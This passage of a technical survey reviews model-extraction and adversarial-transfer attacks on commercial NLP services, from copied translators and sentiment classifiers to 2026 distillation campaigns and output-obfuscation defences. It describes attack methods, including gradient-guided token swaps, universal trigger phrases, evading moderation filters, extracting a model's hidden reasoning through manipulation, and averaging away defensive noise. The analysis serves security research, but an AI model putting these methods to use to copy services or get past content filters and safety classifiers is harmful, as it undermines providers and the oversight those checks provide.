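Every copy's BLEU score was within 0.8 points of its victim's. Similarity varied more, and fell by 3.5 points when a convolutional network copied a Transformer. Two Transformers trained on the same human translations with different random seeds had a similarity of 62.1. Even the copy that had a different architecture from its victim and was trained on a different kind of text was slightly more similar to its victim than that. Wallace and colleagues also found that a model learned faster from the victim's translations than from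 human ones, probably because machine translations are simpler.

The team did not train a convolutional copy of the convolutional victim, so the last row of the table has no matched baseline. They also did not attack the mismatched pairs. The trial experiments therefore show that a mismatched architecture barely harms a copy's translations, but not how it affects the transfer of adversarial examples. In He's experiments on AG News, a mismatch reduced transfer far more than it reduced accuracy.

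### Copies of Google, Bing and Systran

The team sent about 4.5 million English sentences from a public translation dataset to the Google, Bing and Systran translation services, and trained a large Transformer to imitate each service's German output. They tested these models on news text similar to the queries and on TED talks, which are unlike them.

| Measure | Google | Bing | Systran |
|---|---|---|---|
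| Service's BLEU on news | 32.0 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Copy's BLEU on news | 31.5 | 32.4 | 27.6 |
| Service's BLEU on talks | 32.0 | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Copy's BLEU on talks | 31.1 | 32.0 | 31.4 |
| Similarity of copy and service on news | 65.6 | 67.7 | 69.0 |

The copies scored within 0.6 points of the services on news and 0.9 on talks. A copy of Google's Nepali-to-English translator, trained on roughly two million queries, scored 22.0 against Google's 22.1. The best public system for that pair scored 15.1, so this copy gave the attacker a better translator than any they could have downloaded.

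At the official prices, the 641 million characters of English would have cost $12,803 at Google and $6,000 at Bing. Wallace and colleagues also described a cheaper method, in which a program types each sentence into a service's free demonstration page. At five seconds a sentence, this would take about 6,200 machine hours and cost about $10 on the cheapest rented computers. The method depends on the page not limiting the number of requests, which they noted was true of many pages.

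### Attacking the live translators

The attacks use the copy's gradients. Write $e_i$ for the vector of the token at position $i$ of the input, and $L$ for a loss that is small when the copy makes the mistake the attacker wants. Replacing this token with one whose vector is $e'$ changes the loss by approximately

$$(e' - e_i)\cdot \nabla_{e_i} L.$$

The attacker calculates this for every token in the vocabulary, runs the copy on the 50 most promising replacements, and keeps the best. The process repeats until the copy makes the mistake.

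In a targeted flip, the attacker tries to change a chosen word of the translation into a particular wrong word. Changing "100°F" to "102°F" in a plea for help made Google's German translation give the temperature as 22°C. In a nonsense attack, the attacker starts with a hostile sentence and replaces its words for as long as the translation stays the same, which leaves gibberish that the service still translates as a threat.

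The team tested both attacks on 200 news sentences. For the flips, they tried to change a random word in the translation to its antonym.

| Attack and measure | Google | Bing | Systran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted flips, success on the copy | 87.5% | 79.5% | 77.0% |
| Targeted flips, tokens changed | 10.1% | 10.7% | 13.3% |
| Targeted flips, transfer to the live service | 22.0% | 12.0% | 23.0% |
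| Nonsense, success on the copy | 88.0% | 90.5% | 91.0% |
| Nonsense, tokens changed | 34.3% | 29.2% | 37.4% |
| Nonsense, transfer to the live service | 17.5% | 14.5% | 11.0% |

The transfer rates are probably shares of all 200 sentences, although the team describes them as shares of the attacks that had succeeded on the copy. All six rates are multiples of half a percent, and for Google's flips, 22.0% of 175 successes would be 38.5 sentences, which is not a whole number. If the rates are shares of all 200, transfer among successful attacks only would be about 25%, 15% and 30% for flips, and 20%, 16% and 12% for nonsense.

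Two further attacks use a phrase meant to damage the translation of any text. Adding the German word "Siehe" ("see") seven times to an English sentence made Systran's output almost unrelated to its original translation, with a BLEU of 5.46 between the two, compared with 62.2 or 58.8 after adding seven random tokens. The team also found a phrase that made Bing omit both the phrase and everything after it from the translation in 76 of 100 test inputs. They measured each attack on only one service, but an attacker can try several phrases and needs only one that transfers.

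### How much the copying contributed

He and colleagues left open whether their adversarial examples transferred because the surrogate had learned from the victim or merely because the two models were alike. Wallace and colleagues included a control for this, training the same large Transformer on the public dataset's human translations, without any of Google's output, and attacking that model. Its adversarial examples transferred to Google 8.8% of the time, about half as often as those from the copy trained on Google's output. The team does not say which attack this was, but the ratio fits the nonsense attack, in which the copy's examples transferred 17.5% of the time. An attacker with public data and no copy would therefore have had roughly half the success, without paying for 4.5 million queries.

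In the second control, a laboratory experiment, attacks transferred 11.5% of the time between two Transformers trained on separate halves of the TED data, with neither trained on the other's output. By contrast, 38% of nonsense attacks transferred from a copy to its laboratory victim, in a baseline measured for testing a defence. The same kind of attack succeeded only 11.0% to 17.5% of the time on the live services.

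Attackers without a copy of the victim model fooled the laboratory model and Google at similar rates (11.5% and 8.8%). Having a copy raised the success rate by 26.5 points in the laboratory and, if the 8.8% does refer to nonsense attacks, by about 9 points against Google.

The most likely reason is that the laboratory copy shared the victim's architecture, training settings and source sentences, whereas the attacker had to guess all of these for Google. A commercial service may also correct or normalise its input before translating, which could undo some of the edits. The two results are not directly comparable, though, because the laboratory models translated in the opposite direction, from German to English, and the team used different test sentences.

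A poor copy does not seem to be the explanation. On ordinary text, the copies' similarity to the services ranged from 65.6 to 69.0, close to the 69.7 of the matched laboratory pair. Systran's copy was the most similar to its original and had the lowest nonsense transfer, while Google's was the least similar and had the highest. Three services are too few to show a trend, but He's copies also had very different transfer rates despite nearly equal accuracy.

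Laboratory transfer rates should thus probably be read as upper limits, especially where the surrogate and victim start from the same public model. If the 47.5% transfer rate that He reported for matched BERT-base models shrank in the same proportion as the nonsense attack's did, it would be 14% to 22% on a live classifier. This estimate is very rough because it applies a ratio from translation to classification, but live tests of classifiers have produced similar figures.

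### TextBugger on sentiment and toxicity services

*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) is the earliest large test on commercial classifiers. Its direct attack first sends each sentence of a review to the service separately, to find the sentences that most affect the classification. It then ranks the words in those sentences by how much deleting each one changes the service's confidence, as TextFooler does. For each important word, it tries five changes: inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, replacing a character with a similar-looking or neighbouring one, or substituting a near-synonym. It keeps the change that lowers the service's confidence most, and stops if the text becomes too different from the original.

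They attacked nine online sentiment services and one downloadable model with film reviews, and several toxicity detectors with comments from Wikipedia. They also built adversarial examples on three offline models (a logistic regression, a convolutional network and an LSTM) and sent them to the services. The table gives the results for the best-known services. Its last column shows the lowest and highest rates among the three offline models.

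| Service and texts | Accuracy before | Direct attack's success | Words changed | Transfer from offline models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, IMDB | 85.3% | 70.1% | 1.9% | 15.1–27.4% |
| IBM Watson, IMDB | 89.6% | 97.1% | 8.6% | 14.5–27.3% |
| Microsoft Azure, IMDB | 89.6% | 100% | 5.7% | 24.8–31.4% |
| Amazon, IMDB | 75.3% | 100% | 1.2% | 19.0–25.1% |
| Google, MR | 76.7% | 86.9% | 3.8% | 21.0–31.3% |
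| IBM Watson, MR | 84.0% | 98.8% | 4.6% | 21.9–25.3% |
| Microsoft Azure, MR | 67.5% | 96.8% | 4.2% | 17.7–39.5% |
| Amazon, MR | 73.9% | 95.7% | 4.8% | 18.7–29.8% |
| Google's Perspective, comments | 98.7% | 60.1% | 5.6% | 23.1–38.1% |

Direct search worked about as well on commercial services as on laboratory models. On Amazon's service, changing two or three words of a 215-word review was always enough to change the classification. Li and colleagues report that the attack took 4.6 seconds per text on Amazon's service and 99 seconds on IBM's, but they don't report the number of queries, so the cost of an attack is unknown.

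The altered texts also kept their meaning better than TextFooler's did. In one study, 297 participants gave 94.9% of the altered texts and 95.5% of the unaltered ones their original label, and noticed only 30% of the inserted errors. This is plausible, since readers correct small typos without effort.

Transfer attacks succeeded much less often than direct search, mostly between 15% and 40% of the time. The offline models were trained on public data with true labels rather than on the services' answers, so these figures are comparable to those for Wallace's control, not his copies. The figures may also include ordinary mistakes. Amazon misclassified 24.7% of the IMDB reviews before any edits, which is about the same as the transferred attacks' success rate. If the team did not first remove those reviews, the attack may have achieved nothing there. Perspective's result is more trustworthy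 because it misclassified only 1.3% of the original comments, so the 23% to 38% success rate must come almost entirely from the edits.

The offline models were also far from what an attacker would choose now. None was pretrained or trained to copy the services. A BERT surrogate trained on a service's outputs might have done better, but Google had released BERT only shortly before the *TextBugger* paper appeared in December 2018.

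### Copies that outperform the service

In *Student Surpasses Teacher*, Xu, He and colleagues (2021) argued that an attacker who wants to sell a rival product has customers in one field and unlabelled texts from that field. The attacker can get labels for these texts from one or more general-purpose services and train a specialised model on them.

The team copied two sentiment services, Google Cloud and IBM Cloud, by fine-tuning BERT on the probabilities the services returned for film-review sentences (SST) and financial texts. For German-to-English translation, they fine-tuned mBART, a public multilingual model, on Google's and Bing's translations of legal texts and the Koran. They scored both the services and the copies against human labels or translations, using accuracy for sentiment and BLEU for translation.

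| Texts | Service | Service's score | Copy's score | Query cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Google | 84.62% | 88.26% | $5 |
| Film reviews | IBM | 87.26% | 89.17% | Free |
| Film reviews | Both together | – | 89.75% | $5 |
| Financial | Google | 68.35% | 83.85% | Free |
| Financial | IBM | 58.73% | 85.01% | Free |
| Financial | Both together | – | 89.82% | Free |
| Legal | Google | 30.43 | 31.99 | $6,822 |
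| Legal | Bing | 34.22 | 35.45 | $3,396 |
| Legal | Both together | – | 34.94 | $10,218 |
| Koran | Google | 14.31 | 14.63 | $1,211 |
| Koran | Bing | 13.24 | 13.71 | $590 |
| Koran | Both together | – | 15.25 | $1,801 |

Every copied model outperformed the service it learned from. The gains were small for translation and very large for financial sentiment, where IBM's service classified only 59% of the texts correctly. Combining two services helped except on legal texts, where Google's translations were worse than Bing's and weakened the combination.

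Laboratory experiments with known architectures showed the same pattern. A RoBERTa victim trained on long IMDB reviews scored 89.40% on SST, and its BERT copy scored 90.72%. A BERT that learned from both a BERT victim and a RoBERTa victim reached 91.57%, about the same as a BERT trained on human labels (91.49%). On financial texts, training on human labels still gave a much higher score, 97.72% against 90.53%.

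Xu and colleagues explain the gains by domain adaptation, meaning that the copy specialises in the new field while the service does not. They support this with a bound on the copy's error in the new field,

$$\varepsilon_{\text{copy}} \le \varepsilon_{\text{victim}} + 2d + \Delta,$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{victim}}$ is the victim's error in its own field, $d$ measures how far apart the two fields are, and $\Delta$ is how much copy and victim disagree. The bound does not account for the result, however. It is lowest when $\Delta$ is zero, which is when the copy behaves exactly like the victim, so it gives no reason to expect that a copy will do better. A simpler account is that many of a service's errors on unfamiliar text follow no pattern. A model trained on thousands of its answers learns the regular part and smooths over the rest.

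The savings depend on the task. At five cents a label, human labels for the financial texts would have cost $98 and produced a much better classifier than the free copy. The team estimates that human translation of the two million legal sentences would have cost $1.6 million.

These copies are less useful to an attacker who wants to make the service misclassify texts. IBM's service and its copy differed in accuracy by 26 points on the financial texts, so they gave different answers on at least 26% of them. Xu and colleagues left attacks through such copies for future work.

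### Results with a date

Wallace and colleagues state that their attacks worked as of April 2020. Every live test result is similarly tied to its date, and publishing it can make it obsolete. Wallace's team reported the flaws to all three translation companies and gave them the proposed defence. The companies that Li's team contacted replied that they would fix the flaws in the next version. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini's attack.

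According to *Optimus* (2025), a study of toxicity filters, Perspective runs on a multilingual model based on BERT. Li's team must have attacked an earlier system, since they did their work around the time of BERT's release, so their 60.1% does not describe the service of recent years. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) still describes Perspective as susceptible to misspelled insults and to negation, so the weakness to typos seems to have persisted after the model changed. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs the service, will shut it down after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) counts 223 research papers that used Perspective, including 83 that evaluated it, and nobody will be able to rerun those evaluations on the original service after the shutdown.

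A live test shows that a product made certain errors on a given date, with whatever filters the provider had in front of the model. It cannot explain a low transfer rate, because an unknown service may differ from the surrogate or simply be hard to fool. Yuan's subtraction of the base rate requires a second copy of the victim model, which only the provider has. The nearest substitute is to attack the same service directly and compare the results, which one recent study makes possible.

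### Live tests from 2026

Liu and colleagues also attacked the sentiment services of Alibaba Cloud and Google Cloud with 100 Yelp reviews, using the same four surrogates as against the laboratory BERT. The transfer attacks again had ten attempts per review, and the direct attacks had 100 queries. They calculated the rates only from reviews that the service had classified correctly before the attack.

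| Attack | Type | BERT in the laboratory | Alibaba Cloud | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | Direct, uses scores | 45.9% | 56.5% | 17.5% |
| BBA | Direct, uses scores | 44.0% | 58.7% | 30.9% |
| LeapAttack | Direct, labels only | 31.7% | 59.8% | 29.9% |
| HQA-Attack | Direct, labels only | 34.4% | 55.4% | 37.1% |
| TextFooler on an ensemble | Transfer | 27.5% | 18.6% | 16.5% |
| Word replacement rules | Transfer | 42.7% | 9.8% | 18.6% |
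| Liu and colleagues' attack | Transfer | 93.0% | 64.1% | 75.3% |

All three transfer attacks did worse on both services than on BERT. Alibaba's service was no more robust than BERT, since all four direct attacks succeeded more often on it. The transferred examples probably failed there because the service differs from the surrogates. On Google's service, some direct attacks succeeded more often than on BERT and others less often, so some of the drop in transfer success may come from a more resistant model.

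Some attacks lost more of their laboratory success than others. The replacement rules, which follow Yuan's method, kept less than a quarter of theirs on Alibaba and less than half on Google. Liu's attack kept about 70% on Alibaba and 80% on Google. Trying ten different versions of each text may protect an attacker against a wrong guess about the victim model, because only one has to work.

The percentages are consistent with small samples of 92 correctly classified reviews for Alibaba and 97 for Google, so Liu's rates are uncertain by about ten points either way. On Alibaba, Liu's attack fooled the service on 59 reviews and LeapAttack did so on 55, so the only advantage of Liu's attack there is that it needed a tenth of the queries. On Google, it fooled the service on 73 reviews, compared with 36 for the best direct attack, a difference too large to be chance.

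In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) attacked four misinformation detectors that, unlike a hosted BERT, look up evidence for a claim before judging it. Word-level and character-level attacks built on surrogates fooled the modern detectors at most 3.90% of the time. When language models rewrote the whole claim, with a limit of ten queries and feedback only on whether each attempt had worked, success rose to between 19.95% and 40.34%. The extreme architecture mismatch between the surrogates and the detectors nearly eliminated transfer. The surrogates did not imitate the lookup step, and a synonym that confuses a classifier need not change which evidence the detector finds.

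Content filters were vulnerable even when attackers could not see the model. In *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen moderation systems, including commercial services, and reduced their detection rates to below 1% with three queries per text. More than 86% of human readers still recognised the harmful content.

*Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, notes that there is still little research on such services. Shen and colleagues copied Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service, but no newer study seems to have used a commercial classifier to repeat Wallace's comparison between a surrogate trained on the service's answers and one trained without them.

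## Reports of extraction from providers and governments

Wallace's team copied commercial translators to show that it could be done. In 2026, three American AI companies and the US government reported that competitors were copying paid services on a larger scale to build their own products. These services are generative models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, which write text on request. The copier trains its own model on the service's answers, much as Krishna and colleagues did with BERT classifiers.

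The industry calls this distillation, and Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, treats "distillation attack" and "model extraction attack" as the same thing. However, Krishna's attacker wanted a classifier that gives the same answers as the victim model, whereas a company that distils Claude wants to improve its own model, for example at programming, and gains nothing from repeating Claude's mistakes.

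### What the providers and agencies reported

Anthropic published the first detailed account, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, on February 23, 2026. The company accused three Chinese developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges (requests and their replies) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services that resell access from large pools of accounts.

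OpenAI and Google made similar complaints that month. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions. Google described an attack of 100,000 queries on its Gemini model, about as many as He and colleagues needed to copy their AG News classifier. In an April memo, the White House accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" campaigns. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) quotes the White House's complaint that distillation can remove a model's guardrails.

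Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports much larger figures. Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba between May and July, the largest campaign it had measured, and over 23 million by Moonshot. It had disrupted attacks by seven Chinese developers since February.

On September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They also allege that distillation is the core of how these companies develop AI.

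The last disclosure, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, came on September 30. The operators wanted the model's protected reasoning, the internal working that OpenAI withholds from the final answer. They manipulated the model into reproducing it in a form they could read, without breaking the encryption or getting into stored conversations.

A provider that hides its model's reasoning limits what an attacker can see, much like a classifier host that returns only the top label. Copiers have tried to extract the hidden reasoning. Anthropic describes one developer that sent over twelve thousand test requests, each with a different method of extracting Claude's reasoning. Nearly all failed, but the developer used the few that worked in a larger campaign. Label-only attacks on classifiers also rely on seeing which attempts succeed.

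### Few queries per account

CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported an earlier figure from Anthropic of 28.8 million exchanges over six weeks for Alibaba. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) gives the numbers for the OpenAI campaign. The table shows the number of exchanges per account in each campaign.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account |
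|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on Claude, reported in February | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 |
| Alibaba on Claude, six weeks | 28.8 million | 25,000 | About 1,150 |
| Alibaba on Claude, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
| Moonshot on Claude, forwarded requests over ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 56 |
| Campaign against OpenAI, July 24 and 25 | 16,000 | 4,000 | 4 |

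Alibaba's accounts each sent enough requests on the peak day to stand out. A provider would be unlikely to find the accounts in the last two rows by counting requests, because many ordinary customers send more than four or even fifty-six.

Anthropic says that Moonshot silently forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's replies as coming from its Kimi model, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Real people wrote these requests for their own purposes, so the wording would not have looked suspicious. Krishna and colleagues had to make up queries from Wikipedia, and their copied models did worse on the harder tasks as a result. A competitor can avoid this problem by using its own customers' requests. Customers also lose some privacy, since the requests that reached Claude from DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot contained names, email addresses and company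 data of hundreds of people.

### How the providers noticed

In February, Anthropic listed three signs of extraction: a very large volume of requests in a few narrow areas, highly repetitive wording, and subjects that are most useful for training a model. Each request may look ordinary on its own. Anthropic's example is an instruction to act as an expert data analyst, which became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

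Account and traffic data gave further clues. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. Metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's traffic matched its published product plans, and it redirected nearly half of that traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. This quick switch is weaker evidence than it may seem, since many paying customers also move to new models quickly.

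The three agencies add signs that billing departments could look for, such as heavy use relative to the subscription price and new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage. They also advise providers to share data, because copiers spread their requests over several companies and cloud platforms.

The copiers have adapted to such checks. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed its copying requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one pool of Alibaba's accounts, the traffic soon moved to another. OpenAI first saw low-level activity on July 1 and fully stopped it on July 28, by which time there were 15,000 suspicious users. Providers cannot count the campaigns they missed, so we cannot tell from the published totals how often copying goes undetected.

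### The other side

Everyone in this dispute accepts distillation as a normal method. Anthropic calls it "widely used and legitimate" and says developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. The US agencies also call it legitimate and useful. In February, Anthropic objected that the three companies had broken its terms of service and regional restrictions. In September, it added that such campaigns typically depend on fake identities, stolen credit cards and stolen access keys. Such fraud is a crime however the answers are used, but it is much less clear whether it is legal to pay for the answers and then train on them.

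Fortune (2026) asked where illicit copying ends and standard industry practice begins, and discussed Anthropic's complaint alongside the company's own $1.5 billion settlement with authors. The settlement concerned Anthropic's use of books, so it is not evidence of whether the 16 million exchanges took place, but it explains why some readers had limited sympathy.

The accused companies have mostly kept quiet. None of the three had responded publicly when the trade publication TechInformed covered the February accusations, and Moonshot did not answer CyberScoop's request for comment on a later accusation. The Chinese government responded to the advisory instead. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's progress in AI to self-reliance. As Stan points out, the ministry did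 not address the claims about individual companies or how they routed their requests, and no company is known to have done so either.

The commerce ministry answered differently. In the state news agency Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry calls the accusations groundless but spends most of its reply defending distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use. It says that some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models, and it complains of a double standard. But many Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download, and learning from a published model is different from using fake accounts to reach a closed one. The complaint would be valid if the American companies had distilled the Chinese models by fraud.

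### How much the reports prove

The evidence is strongest that the traffic occurred. Providers have logs of every request, Anthropic and OpenAI both describe large coordinated campaigns, and nobody has offered another explanation for the tens of thousands of linked accounts.

Attribution to a particular company is harder to check. Anthropic claims high confidence and names the kinds of evidence it used, but it published totals and descriptions, not the underlying records. The proxy networks also complicate attribution, because accounts that Anthropic traced to Alibaba carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi too. OpenAI attributed only a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, and said it was unclear whether the rest was related. Johnson notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for the link and declined to say more "for security reasons". A few weeks earlier,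 Anthropic had accused Moonshot of using a closely similar technique. This lends OpenAI's claim some support, but the accusations may not be independent because American developers share such information.

Researchers raised the same objection in July, when US officials accused Moonshot of distilling an American model to build Kimi K3. They pointed to the lack of evidence, and some cited the model's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

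The advisory is more specific than the White House memo, but it contains at least one error. The agencies allege that DeepSeek collected data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, and they list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, after the alleged collection period. The advisory itself dates R1 to early 2025, so neither model can have helped train the original R1. DeepSeek kept updating V3 until late 2025, which may mean that the agencies got the dates wrong rather than the list. The models that Moonshot allegedly used also include gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had published for anyone to download, so not every entry in these lists is an established case of theft.

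How much the copiers benefited is the least certain part of these reports, because a provider can't see how its answers are used. Anthropic states that Alibaba used the transcripts to train versions 3.5 to 3.7 of its Qwen models, but doesn't explain how it knows. It also states that its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. That is plausible, given how little data Krishna's copies needed, but Anthropic published no figures with the claim.

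The accusers also have something to gain. Anthropic used its February post to argue for export controls on advanced chips, a policy it had long supported, and the American companies compete with the ones they accuse. The US and Chinese governments are rivals in the same industry. These interests don't make the reports false, but they are a reason to rely on the traffic counts more than on the conclusions about strategy.

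### What carries over to a text classifier

These campaigns make the query budgets in the laboratory studies look realistic. The 112,000 queries behind He's AG News copy would come to fewer than six per account if spread over the 20,000 accounts of that proxy network. The 1,536 queries that Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues used to solve for the head of a frozen encoder would need only a few accounts, or a single customer sending them over a longer period.

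Extraction would probably be harder to detect on a classifier than on a general assistant. Large volumes of similar requests on a narrow subject are unusual for an assistant, but a company that screens comments sends them to a toxicity service every day. A classifier also receives only the text to be classified, so its provider wouldn't see the kind of instructions that exposed some of the copiers. The provider could still see shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

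The reports include no measurements of how often a copy agreed with the model it learned from, and no tests of adversarial transfer, meaning whether inputs that mislead the copy also mislead the original. Agreement may be low. The agencies allege that DeepSeek learned from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and a model trained on the outputs of four others is unlikely to reproduce the particular errors of any one of them. Xu's team usually got a more accurate classifier by combining two services, which helps someone building a rival product but may not help someone looking for one service's mistakes.

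### Attacks on hosted classifiers outside the laboratory

No provider seems to have reported that a customer copied its sentiment, toxicity or topic service. The closest documented case involves a spam filter. In 2019, security researchers Will Pearce and Nick Landers found that Proofpoint's email filter wrote its scores into the headers of the messages it processed. They collected the scores, trained a copy of the filter on them, and used the copy to learn which words would give an email a better score. The attack has both stages of He's design, extraction and then transfer, and it worked on a commercial product. The public vulnerability database lists the flaw as CVE-2019-20634, but the entry gives no transfer rate.

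Anthropic's September report contains a more recent but vaguer example. Anthropic uses classifiers to screen requests to Claude for dangerous biology, and it says researchers linked to hostile states have tried to evade them. It found that the classifiers worked well in the areas they were designed for but could not distinguish harmful from medical purposes when the same research serves both. The report does not mention anyone training a surrogate of these classifiers.

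The lack of reports is weak evidence that extraction attacks are rare. A copier who sends a few thousand reviews looks like a customer, and a provider that noticed would have little reason to announce it. But the motive for theft has probably shrunk. Anyone can fine-tune a free encoder, or pay to have a generative model label texts, so stealing a sentiment classifier saves little, though an attacker who wants to get past a filter still has a reason to copy it.

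### Which services remain

Hosted sentiment services still exist in 2026, including the two that Liu's team attacked. Perspective, a toxicity service publicly known to run on a BERT-family model, will close at the end of the year, which will make it harder to say which large public services still use such models.

The other big providers disclosed less about their models but returned fairly detailed answers, at least in 2025; the interfaces may have changed since.

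| Service | What it returned in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Google Cloud, sentiment | A score from −1 to 1, and a second number for the strength of emotion |
| Amazon Comprehend, sentiment | A label, and a confidence score for each of four classes |
| Microsoft Azure, sentiment | A label, and a confidence score for each of three classes |
| Microsoft Azure, harmful content | A severity level for each kind of harm |
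| OpenAI, moderation | A yes-or-no flag and a score for each kind of harm |

Amazon's and Microsoft's sentiment services returned soft labels. These would be enough for the algebraic attack if the service used a linear head on a frozen public encoder, but outsiders don't know whether any of them did. Microsoft's severity levels revealed less. OpenAI said it built its 2024 moderation model on GPT-4o, so a BERT surrogate would have a very different architecture. The BERT copy in *HateBench* still agreed closely with OpenAI's service, but in He's experiments a good copy did not guarantee that attacks would transfer.

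## Trials of defences

The easiest thing for a host to change is how much its answers contain. He and colleagues tried this on their four BERT services. For each setting they copied the service again, searched the new copy for damaging typos and sent the altered texts to the service. In some trials they applied a temperature $\tau$, which divides the logits before the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

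Logits of 2 and 0 give the top category a probability of 0.88 at the normal temperature of 1, 0.98 at 0.5 and 0.60 at 5. At a temperature of zero, the output reveals only the label. In other trials, random noise was added to the probabilities, and enough noise changes the top category. The table gives the accuracy of the AG News service and its copy, and the transfer rates for all four tasks. Each copy was built with as many queries as its victim had training texts.

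| What the service returns | AG News, service | AG News, copy | Transfer, AG News | Transfer, Trustpilot | Transfer, Yelp | Transfer, blog posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probabilities | 94.5% | 90.5% | 47.5% | 48.6% | 35.5% | 64.9% |
| Label only | 94.5% | 90.0% | 33.0% | 40.2% | 21.6% | 51.4% |
| Sharper probabilities (0.5) | 94.5% | 90.3% | 33.1% | 50.9% | 20.6% | 61.5% |
| Flatter probabilities (5) | 94.5% | 90.9% | 53.3% | 58.7% | 36.1% | 66.7% |
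| Light noise (0.05) | 94.3% | 90.1% | 40.3% | 55.0% | 29.2% | 64.0% |
| Medium noise (0.20) | 94.3% | 90.2% | 35.4% | 49.7% | 25.4% | 52.2% |
| Heavy noise (0.50) | 76.4% | 89.0% | 20.0% | 28.3% | 16.6% | 32.8% |

### Returning only the label

Returning only the label, without the probabilities, cut the transfer rate by 8 to 15 points on every task and did not reduce the service's accuracy. The AG News copy lost half a point of accuracy, and the largest loss was 2.6 points, on blog posts. Krishna and colleagues had concluded from similar figures that hiding the probabilities is not a viable defence. That is true if the attacker wants a working classifier, but hiding them does help against an attacker looking for inputs the service misclassifies. A copy trained on the probabilities learns how close the service came to a different answer, and the search for adversarial examples probably relies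 on that.

In He's tests, returning only labels protected the victim about as much as an architecture mismatch did. The attacker got 32.7% from a BERT copy of an XLNet-large victim that returned full probabilities, and 33.0% from a BERT copy of a BERT victim that returned only labels. The team did not combine the two, so we don't know whether a host that hides both its encoder and its probabilities gets twice the protection.

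Labels also deprive the attacker of the log probabilities needed to solve for the head of a frozen encoder. A milder temperature does not. It only turns the attacker's equations into

$$\log p_i - \log p_1 = \frac{(a_i - a_1)\cdot y + (b_i - b_1)}{\tau},$$

and solving them gives the victim's head divided by $\tau$, which reproduces every answer the service returns. Sharper probabilities therefore did as well as labels in the transfer tests on AG News and Yelp, but they would not slow the algebra at all, unless the service also rounds them heavily.

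This defence makes the service less useful to customers in a way that accuracy doesn't measure. For example, a company that sends only doubtful comments to a human moderator needs the score to identify them. The defence also does little against an attacker who searches for adversarial texts by querying the service directly, since label-only attacks flip most texts within a few hundred queries. Compared with no defence, flattening the probabilities increased transfer on all four tasks, perhaps because it makes the small probabilities of the other categories large enough for the attacker's copy to learn from.

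### Adding noise

On every task, returning only the label led to a lower transfer rate than medium noise and did not reduce accuracy. Medium noise reduced accuracy by at most 1.7 points, but on Trustpilot it did not reduce transfer at all. A host therefore has no reason to choose medium noise unless its customers insist on scores.

Heavy noise cut transfer by more than half on AG News and Yelp, by almost half on blog posts and by two fifths on Trustpilot. It also made the service much less accurate. On AG News, the service fell from 94.5% to 76.4%, below the copy's 89.0%, and the copies also outperformed the service on the other three tasks. Like the copies that Xu's team made, these largely average out random errors, which paying customers cannot do because they get each answer only once.

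The transfer rates under heavy noise must exclude errors caused by the noise itself, because the noisy AG News service misclassified 23.6% of ordinary stories but supposedly only 20.0% after the attack. The figures for Trustpilot and blog posts show the same discrepancy. For a spammer who only needs some messages to get through, a service this noisy is easier to beat than one with no defence.

An attacker who expects noise can deliberately reduce it. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) describes the smoothing attack, in which the attacker sends several slightly altered versions of each input and averages the answers. The alterations stop the host from defeating the averaging by giving the same text the same noise every time. Averaging 16 answers with independent noise cuts the noise to a quarter, but it also multiplies the bill by 16, from $112 to $1,792 for He's AG News copy.

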